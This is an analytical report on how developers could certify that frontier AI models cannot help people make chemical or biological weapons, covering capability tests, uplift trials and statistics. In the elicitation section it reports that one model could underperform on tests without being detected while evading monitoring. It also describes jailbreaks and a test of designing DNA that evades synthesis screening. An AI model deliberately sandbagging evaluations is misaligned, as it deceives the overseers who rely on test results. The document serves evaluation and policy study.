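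Brookings explained that a perjury conviction requires a person to willfully state something they know is false, and that prosecutors rarely bring such charges. Ball's developer would be guilty only if it had lied in its certificate, and an attacker's later use of the model does not show that it did. When a company certifies a model it has not yet trained, it can lie about what it believes and what evidence it has, for example by leaving out an alarming result from a smaller test model, and a certificate ought to deter such lies.

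The perjury provision would probably still have had some chilling effect, because an investigation is expensive even without charges, and Brookings mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the provision. But a developer whose lawyers told it not to sign could still have trained and released its model under the protocol. Fear of perjury would mostly have pushed cautious companies to do more safety work, at some cost, rather than leave the field.

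### The removal of the exemption

The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 with the exemption still in it, and the Assembly then removed the exemption. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on June 18, lists the removal among amendments that would "clarify and strengthen" the bill. Every developer of a covered model would now need a shutdown capability and a protocol before training. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing one of the listed harms, and it would have to file a certification of compliance every year while the model was in use. The committee argued that these requirements were not onerous, because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million in computing power and because they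 resembled what developers already claimed to do.

There is a good argument that the change raised costs without making anyone safer. If a model can't help with a weapon, requiring a shutdown capability and a yearly filing doesn't prevent any harm. The first models above the computing threshold seemed likely to be unable to do so, so the exemption might have applied to most covered models for a while. It would also have given open-weight developers a clear route to release, because an exempt model needed no safeguards that a user could remove. And it gave companies a reason to invest in better tests, since a convincing result would have saved them money.

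The argument assumes that companies would rarely exempt a dangerous model by mistake. Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose the duties cost $10 million per model, the tests wrongly clear one dangerous model in ten, and a dangerous model that escapes the duties adds $5 billion in expected harm. If a share *p* of covered models is dangerous, then on average per model, in millions of dollars:

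saving from the exemption ≈ 10 × (1 − p)

added harm = p × 0.1 × 5,000 = 500p

The two are equal when *p* is about 2%, so the exemption is worth having only if a smaller share of covered models is dangerous. The break-even point falls if companies that profit from a favorable result test less carefully than these figures assume.

In early 2024, Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that safety testing suggested existing models did not yet have hazardous capabilities, though they showed warning signs. The exemption was therefore probably a good trade-off for the first covered models, and removing it was a mistake at the time. The case for it is much weaker now that the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not qualify. The remaining danger would be that a company exempts a comparable model after testing it less thoroughly.

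### Passage and veto

The bill that reached the governor still required developers to assess whether a model could cause or materially enable mass harm, but a favorable result no longer exempted them from any duty. They would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks. The bill did not create a Frontier Model Division, and developers would have sent their statements of compliance to the Attorney General. Brookings reports that developers who lied in documents submitted to the government would have faced ordinary civil liability instead of perjury charges. The Assembly approved this version 48 to 16 on August 28 and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

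Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it selected models by their cost and size, although smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on evidence and could adapt as the technology changed.

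The limited duty exemption would have answered part of this criticism, because it was the only provision that freed harmless large models from most of the bill's duties. After legislators removed it in June, the bill applied to every model above the cost and computing thresholds, regardless of what the model could do. The exemption would not have addressed Newsom's point about small models, which the bill never covered.

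## Evidence that the model lacks the ability

SB 1047's exemption would have required developers to show that their models could not help with a weapon, but the bill left most of the method to them. Developers can't observe an inability directly, so they start from a threat model, find the steps where an attacker would need help, and pick test tasks that stand in for those steps. Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation) and compare the result with a score the developer set in advance. If the model scores lower, the developer concludes that it can't give the help, though a mistake at any stage can make a dangerous model look harmless.

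### Where an attacker would need help

Anthropic tests against one threat model for each of its two thresholds. CB-1 covers a novice making a known weapon, and CB-2 covers a well-resourced team that lacks the rare expert it needs to develop a novel one. Both thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, so a certificate for all CBRN weapons would need separate evidence on radiological and nuclear ones.

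A threat model is useless if it leaves out the attackers who matter most, and nobody has good data on who they are. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looks for scenarios in which the model could plausibly give enough uplift to add severe expected harm, but acknowledges that its harm estimates are highly uncertain.

The developer then has to find the bottlenecks. If an attack needs every one of its steps, a model that can't help with one of them won't get the attacker to the end, unless the attacker can complete that step some other way. This makes the inability argument practical, because in principle the developer has to prove only one gap. But the gap won't stop a well-funded group that hires someone to do the missing step.

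Modest help at many steps also adds up. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one alone and a 70% chance with the model. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

without the model: 0.5^5 ≈ 3%

with the model: 0.7^5 ≈ 17%

A developer that looked at each step separately would see a moderate improvement, while the attacker's overall chance of success rose more than fivefold. Anthropic therefore studies whether a model can help someone through long, multi-step tasks, as well as whether it answers single dangerous questions.

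### What each kind of test can rule out

Failing a test shows that a model can't do the real step only if the test is no harder than that step, so that anyone who could do the step would pass. Easy tests are therefore the most useful for proving inability, and hard tests are better for proving that a model is dangerous, but developers tend to want one set of tests for both purposes.

Knowledge questions are the easiest and cheapest test to run. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses almost certainly can't guide anyone through laboratory work with them, so a low score is good evidence of inability. A high score proves little, because someone can know the textbook and still fail in the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight companies written after the release of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, found that publicly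 described benchmarks were the most common biological tests, that models quickly reach top scores on them, and that the implications for real risk are uncertain. Public questions can also leak into training data and inflate the scores, but this errs on the side of caution because it makes a harmless model look capable.

Laboratory troubleshooting questions describe a failed experiment, sometimes with a photograph, and the model has to identify the cause. They come closer to testing the help a beginner would need, because people learn much of troubleshooting through practice. A model that does badly on them probably can't replace an experienced colleague who explains why something failed. If a model does well, the developer still needs a trial with human participants to find out whether a beginner could follow its advice.

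In long agent tasks, the model works for hours with software tools to produce a complete design or plan. A failure shows that the model couldn't finish the job alone, but it might still help a person who could fix the one part it got wrong. These tasks are also hard to grade. One of Anthropic's tests asks whether a model can design DNA that gets past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic warns that the automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and pass some that would not, and it intends to drop the test from future system cards. Rejecting valid answers is the more serious problem for an inability argument, because it makes the model's score too low.

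When expert red teams test the model's knowledge rather than its safeguards, they can follow up on promising answers and notice dangers that no one wrote into a test. Anthropic's experts rate uplift on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that only a world-leading expert could give). A low rating shows that these experts got little out of the model in the time they had. Experts are poor judges of what a beginner would gain, because they already know most of what the model might teach. They are a better guide to CB-2, where the attackers would also have scientific training.

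### Getting the model's best performance

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers didn't elicit its best performance. The obvious obstacle is refusal, since a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. To address this, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 for its red teaming and for several scores on the CB-1 tests. Even this version occasionally refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some scientific weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the released model, which it says modestly lowers its confidence.

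The model's budget in a test also matters. In one of the CB-2 tests, the model studies measurements of RNA sequences whose function it does not know, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. Anthropic gave each attempt two hours of tool use and one million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The human participants had two to three hours. Outside reviewers who examined the Mythos 5.1 evidence in September 2026 estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, and they asked Anthropic to raise the model's budget or show how scores change with budget.

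Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page, gives the old price of Fable 5.1 as $50 per million output tokens, so a team with $10,000 could buy roughly 200 budgets of a million tokens each. Anthropic also ran a variant of the test in which Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. The variant changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come from the examples and not the budget, but in either case the standard setup did not show the most the model could do.

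Attackers may also use better software than the testers. Anthropic found that better prompts and tools partly corrected Mythos 5.1's weaknesses, though gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". Some models can underperform on tests without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring.

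### How many failures are enough

Suppose a model attempts a task *n* times and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

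A single success changes the picture considerably. One success in 30 attempts raises the bound from about 10% to about 15%.

Anthropic ran eight attempts per model in each condition of its two CB-2 tests. These tests give graded scores, so eight attempts provide more information than the first row of the table implies. But a developer that ran eight pass-or-fail attempts and reported no successes could not rule out a success rate of 30%.

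Whether 1% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. At a true rate of 1%, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^300). Repeated attempts help only an attacker who can recognize which one worked. In programming, running the code is often enough to tell. In biology, it may take weeks of laboratory work, and Anthropic's red team found that users without the knowledge to challenge the model tended to carry its errors forward. The same test result is therefore more reassuring about a beginner than about a trained team.

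The bound also applies only to the task tested and to the way the testers elicited the model's performance. Running a poor prompt 3,000 times gives a precise measurement of how well the model does with a poor prompt. Suppose the testers think there is a 10% chance that they missed a technique that would raise the success rate to 40%, and that otherwise the true rate equals the upper bound. The expected success rate is then:

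after 300 failures: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 4.9%

after 3,000 failures: 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 4.1%

Ten times as much testing barely changes the conclusion about whether the model lacks the ability. The developer would do better to spend the money on people who are skilled at drawing out what a model can do.

### The results for known weapons

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could no longer argue that its model lacked the ability to help with known weapons. Anthropic later explained that, because the model's test results were improving, it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic science backgrounds. It called its decision to add safeguards precautionary because the tests had not shown that such people could succeed.

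Anthropic has since treated Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the fullest account of the evidence, including the scores Anthropic regards as notable. The first three tests below concern known biological weapons, and the last two novel ones.

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
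| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | Every criterion met for all 10 target pathogens, by at least one method | Every criterion met for 1 of 10 |
| RNA prediction and design | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 human participants, with a higher mark for beating the best of them | Above the 75th percentile, and one attempt beat the best human at prediction |
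| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a simple use of an existing protein model | Better |

The virology questions are the clearest case of a test that can no longer support a claim of inability, because a model has scored more than twice the experts' average on them. The long tasks are closer, since one result cleared the mark by only 0.01, but a developer cannot cite even a narrow pass as evidence of inability.

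The model scored below the threshold only on the DNA test, and Anthropic doubts whether this test means much. The threshold is also high, and fixing it in advance doesn't guarantee that it is in the right place. An attacker would need only one working design, not ten, so a model could be dangerous while scoring far below Anthropic's "low concern" level.

In the card's summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed discussion it says that the results support the view that the model "may" cross the threshold and that full confidence is difficult. Either statement would keep Anthropic from signing a certificate of inability.

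Anthropic also says it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. This is sensible for a company with limited staff, but it means that once a company relies on safeguards, it will probably collect less evidence that its models lack the ability. If it later wanted to return to the inability argument, it would have weaker records to start from.

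### The judgment on novel weapons

In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach CB-2 but called this judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also acknowledged that, without safeguards, the model could give uplift to well-resourced actors. Mythos 5.1 then passed the lower mark on the RNA test and the only mark on the virus-shell test, but Anthropic still placed it below CB-2.

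This may be consistent, because Anthropic describes both tests as early indicators of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. A model can be excellent at designing sequences on a computer and poor at the rest of a long research program. But a test of a necessary ability supports an inability argument only while the model fails it. Once the model passes, the developer needs to find another necessary ability that the model still lacks.

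Anthropic looked for evidence that the model lacked the ability in reports from people who had worked with it, and named four weaknesses as disqualifying. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It showed poor strategic judgment, building on whatever plan the user proposed and offering reassurance about real obstacles until challenged. It sometimes misrepresented the findings of papers it cited. It also gave estimates without acknowledging uncertainty and proposed plans that ignored practical limits such as laboratory space.

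These weaknesses don't offer equal protection. A misreported finding can mislead a beginner for months, but the CB-2 threat model assumes a well-resourced team, which would have scientists to check the papers. Those scientists could also correct a plan that needs more laboratory space than the team has. The team would find it harder to make up for the model's lack of new ideas, because it has no world-leading specialist to supply them.

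Even that gap may be closing. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that its latest model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to go beyond the literature. The best reply is that physicists can check a calculation quickly, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works, while a new biological design needs slow experiments. The obstacle may therefore be the time it takes to check ideas rather than a lack of ideas. If so, better simulations or faster laboratories could weaken the argument even if the model did not change.

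The red team's ratings were mixed. The biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift score of 2, which means that it saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Two of the three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading expert.

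Three people's ratings can't support much of a conclusion about chemistry, especially when they cover most of the scale. If 30% of all qualified chemists would give the model the top rating, the chance that three chosen at random would include none of them is 0.7^3, or about 34%. All five automated tests concern biology, so the chemical half of the CB-2 judgment depends heavily on these three people.

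An exercise with a harmless goal gave more worrying results. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers, Frontier Design Group, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

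CB-2 depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise, and in this exercise the model largely did. The exercise is not decisive, because the specialists were not necessarily world leaders, the teams wrote plans without carrying them out, and there were only five teams. The specialists also caught a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had missed. Still, a developer that had to "reasonably exclude" the ability, as SB 1047 originally required, would have trouble dismissing this result.

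The September reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have crossed CB-2, but objected that the judgment relied too much on the subjective ratings of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and that no outside body had checked it. Outside organizations did take part in the testing. Frontier Design Group helped run the exercise and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded the RNA designs, but each saw only one piece of the evidence. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the overall biological and chemical finding, though it did report testing by the independent evaluator METR for its judgment about automated AI research.

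The reviewers were right on both counts. The more a finding depends on judgment, the more it matters whose judgment it is.

### The same judgment two months later

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings from the system card. Teams worked on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

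Fifteen eight-hour working days is more than seven times as long as the exercise. Graders estimated the 15 days without a comparison group that did the same work without the model. The estimate still suggests that the model's main contribution is speed, which a feasibility score doesn't measure. A team that can produce and discard weak plans seven times as fast may reach a good one sooner, even if no plan from the exercise was good.

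The low feasibility scores may also understate what the model can do. Teams reported significant problems with the software around the model, which the card did not necessarily attribute to the model's ability. An attacker with better software might not have had these problems.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably does not cross CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher score would have changed its mind. He doubts that the method will catch a dangerous model in advance, because each release is only a modest improvement and someone may suddenly find a way around the remaining weaknesses.

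His complaint identifies the biggest problem with the current evidence. Anthropic fixed scores in advance for its automated tests, but crossing them did not decide the outcome. The expert ratings carried more weight, and the card for Mythos 5.1 specifies no rating that would have triggered CB-2. Anthropic could have committed beforehand to treat the threshold as crossed if, for example, a quarter of the experts gave a 4, or if graders could not tell generalists from specialists in two exercises. Without such a rule, a reader can't tell whether the model met a fixed standard or the developer judged it acceptable after seeing the results.

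The threshold itself has also changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's safety policy. A company may have good reasons to revise a definition as it learns more, but a certificate should state the date of its definition and whether the model would also have passed under the previous one.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra says the model reached the company's "Critical" level in cybersecurity but gives no rating for biology. OpenAI had already treated weaker models as High in biology and chemistry, so it could hardly claim that Astra lacks the ability without explaining why the earlier concern no longer applied.

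Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses CBRN risk against two kinds of threshold, called critical and tracked capability levels. The assessment includes outside testing and a check for deliberate underperformance. The report also describes tests of the model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which provide evidence for the safeguards argument.

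### Who can still make the argument

For known biological weapons, the inability argument is doubtful even for many companies behind the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could help someone make such weapons, so a developer whose model is about as good at biology would have to explain why it can rule this out for its own model. A developer might be able to make the argument if its model knows little biology because its training data contained little, but a low rank on general benchmarks would not be enough.

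For novel weapons, Anthropic can still argue that its model lacks the ability, though with less confidence than it had a year ago. To do so honestly, it would present this as a judgment based on experts who tried the model and did not find that it could replace a world-leading specialist, and it would state how many experts there were and how long they had. It could not honestly claim that tests had ruled out the ability, because the model has passed most of the automated ones.

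The argument works best for models that fail easy tests. A small customer-service model that can't answer basic questions about microbiology, even after its developer removes the refusals and gives it good tools, almost certainly can't guide someone to a biological weapon. Its developer could sign the certification after a few weeks of inexpensive testing. If the model is open-weight, the developer would also have to test it after further training on biology, because its users can do that training too.

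## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people complete a task. The model's test scores don't show this, because a person using it may ask the wrong questions, miss a mistake in an answer, or lack the manual skill to follow good advice. In the trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, give everyone the same harmless stand-in task, and compare the groups' results. Because the assignment is random, any difference in talent between the groups is due to chance.

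A trial comes closer to the legal question than a test of the model alone. Statutes such as SB 53 concern what a model contributes to a harm, and the group without the model provides the baseline for that comparison. To run a trial, the developer must also specify what kind of people take part and how much time they have.

### Trials of written plans

For an early trial of GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. They worked on written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, from idea to release. Average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the experts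 with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 higher for the students. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

The research organization RAND reported a similar trial the same month, with 15 small teams. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the trial's result as no significant uplift, with a p-value of 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 64% of the time. Walsh (2024) objected that both organizations may have overstated their conclusions, because they had tested only whether people could plan an attack.

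Anthropic's trials in 2025 also tested only planning. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists no such trial for the other six. One of the six is OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then a year and a half old.

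Anthropic reports that the control group scored 25%. People using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11 points, and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the control group's, just under Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times. But 2.8 times 25% is 70%, which is well within the Opus 4 score's margin of error, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

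When a threshold is expressed as a ratio, whether a model crosses it also depends heavily on how well the control group does. If the control group had scored 40%, a perfect plan would have scored only 2.5 times as much, and no model could have crossed the threshold. A developer could make its model look safer by recruiting more capable participants.

A plan that scores 63% can still fail because of one critical error, and everyone who used Opus 4 made at least one. In a trial of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic therefore counted fatal errors. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would guarantee failure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 fatal errors, and the 10 using the older Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Anthropic would have considered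 an average under 1.8 notable, and neither group came close to that. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

In an earlier trial, people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 fatal errors, fewer than people later made with its successor. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped, or the difference may have been due to chance. A difference of one error between groups of about ten people is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

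The AI company Reflection instead used a competing model, Kimi K3, as the baseline. In Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Kimi or the company's own Beam model. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. This is weak evidence that Beam is no more helpful than Kimi, because one nonzero score in ten is compatible with a true rate of nonzero scores of up to 39%. Nobody worked without a model, so the trial couldn't measure how much more either one helps than a search engine does.

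### Novices compared with experts

The largest gains come from a trial of written and programming tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, worked either with models or without them throughout. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for some participants, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models.

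Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracy rates is closer to 3.5. Anthropic's 2.53 was a ratio of plan scores, so the two results aren't comparable, even though people call both "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because readers can't tell from the word what the researchers measured.

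Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. The experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model would beat an expert with one.

The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. Some users evidently rejected good answers or asked poor questions. A developer that tested only inexperienced users would therefore underestimate what a practiced user could get from the same model.

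### Trials in the laboratory

Few trials have required people to do the physical work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. The task took about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people using OpenAI's o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five using only the internet. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the o1 group and three in the internet-only group had succeeded. Anthropic's laboratory study, which had eight participants, found no evidence of uplift.

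The research group Active Site ran a much larger trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without their safety filters. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

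The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial is therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

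Other results favored the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and the people with models finished about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the model group. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks statistically and estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best available estimate for novices using mid-2025 models, but it comes from an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

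### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A trial's power is its probability of finding a significant difference when there is a real effect of a given size. If *p* and *q* are the true success rates without and with the model, 80% power requires roughly this many people in each group:

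n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 46 |
| 5% | 15% | 137 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 5% | 7% | 2,200 |

Detecting a five-point difference in success rates takes roughly three times as many people as detecting a ten-point difference. Anthropic's groups of eight to ten people could detect only very large differences, although graded scores provide more information per person than a pass or fail.

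Active Site designed its trial assuming success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

This makes "no significant difference" weak support for a certificate. Suppose a regulator initially thinks it equally likely that a model has no effect and that it doubles the odds. The regulator then learns only that a trial with 36% power found nothing significant. That happens 95% of the time if the model has no effect and 64% of the time if it doubles the odds, so the probability of doubled odds is now

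0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%

The trial has moved the regulator only from 50% to 40%. With 80% power, the same result would have moved the regulator to 17%.

A rule that accepted "no significant difference" would also reward bad trials, because the easiest way to get that result is to test very few people. A rule based on the upper confidence limit for uplift would reverse this incentive, because a small trial produces a high limit. In the Active Site trial, the upper end of a 95% interval for the difference in core-task success is about seven percentage points. A developer could report that figure, and a regulator could decide whether it is too high.

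Lowering the limit requires many more participants. Suppose the true success rate is 5% with or without the model. For an 80% chance that the one-sided 95% upper limit falls below five percentage points, a trial needs about 235 people in each group. For a limit below two points, it needs about 1,470 in each group, or roughly 19 times as many people in total as Active Site recruited.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift trials shouldn't rely on significance tests at all, because people vary too much and the trials will be too small. They recommend instead recording in detail where people get stuck. They would also divide the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, which would yield much more data per participant. But a certificate needs a limit that someone can check, and to get one from these detailed observations, a developer would need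 an argument connecting progress on the segments to success at the whole task.

### Who and what the trials leave out

Active Site's participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study the tasks at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend years. More time could increase uplift if people who got further with a model went on to finish, or reduce it if people without one caught up. The participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study, so their motive differed from an attacker's. But they had a stocked laboratory, while an attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention.

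Both laboratory trials tested novices working alone. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that this is probably the wrong group to test, because models will make experts dangerous first. That is plausible, since experts already have the manual skills and can spot bad advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that organized groups can pool their skills and act on information more easily than a lone attacker. States may gain proportionally less because they start from a high level, but even a modest improvement could matter more for them than for other attackers.

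Anthropic has tested teams and trained scientists, but only on written work. In an earlier run of the crop-disease exercise, which Anthropic reported in June 2026, two of the three generalist teams using Mythos 5 beat all three specialist teams. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but again no team worked without the model. In a separate trial on chemical weapons, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three without it, but that control group was very small.

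Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 about two months apart, so an eight-week trial of the first would have ended around when the second came out. Certification requires a finding of little uplift, which doesn't apply to a stronger successor, though a finding of substantial uplift probably does.

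Developers don't run human trials for every model. Anthropic ran none for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more dangerous than Mythos 5. It had earlier reserved its expensive trials for models below the frontier, where the result could decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards. This is a sensible use of money, and those models are also the most likely to qualify for a certificate of inability.

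### Why written and laboratory results differ

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Participants in Active Site's trial could use o3 that summer, but it did not measurably help them complete the core tasks.

Part of the explanation is that a written answer can come straight from the model, while a laboratory result also depends on the user's manual skill and observation. Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample sterile. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and audio repeatedly told people to press a red button that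 did not exist on their equipment.

Novices also struggle to recognize bad advice. Active Site's participants got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. People with models ordered their materials sooner, but they were no more likely to order the right ones. A trained biologist would probably have caught some of these mistakes, so the gap between written and laboratory results may be smaller for experts.

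A certificate that a model doesn't help people make a weapon should rest on laboratory results where they exist, because making a weapon is physical work. Even laboratory results need to be carefully converted into estimates of risk. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

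Written trials still have two uses. First, SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", and novices who outscore experts with a model's help are good evidence that it can provide such assistance, whether or not they could complete the work in a laboratory. Second, a written trial is a cheap first test. If a model barely improves people's plans, and the upper limit on the improvement is low, it probably won't help them much in the laboratory either. If it improves their answers as much as the models in Zhang and colleagues' trial did, the developer needs a laboratory trial with a low upper limit before it can sign. None of the trials so far has produced such a limit.

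## Evidence that safeguards stop the help

A developer that cannot show that its model's uplift is small has to argue instead that people who would misuse the help cannot get it. The evidence for this concerns filters, accounts, hiring and computer security more than biology, and it can go out of date as soon as an engineer changes a setting.

### What each layer stops

Developers combine several layers of protection because each has different gaps. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Testers measure how often it declines, both when asked plainly and when they use jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Refusal training deters casual misuse but has often failed to stop persistent people. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), when the company first committed to stronger safeguards, almost anyone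 could find and use a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on most questions in a subject.

Classifiers are separate AI systems that check the user's requests and the model's answers and block the dangerous ones. They can err by letting a dangerous request through (a false negative) or by blocking a harmless one (a false positive). A developer can reduce either kind of error by accepting more of the other, so one error rate is nearly useless as evidence without the other.

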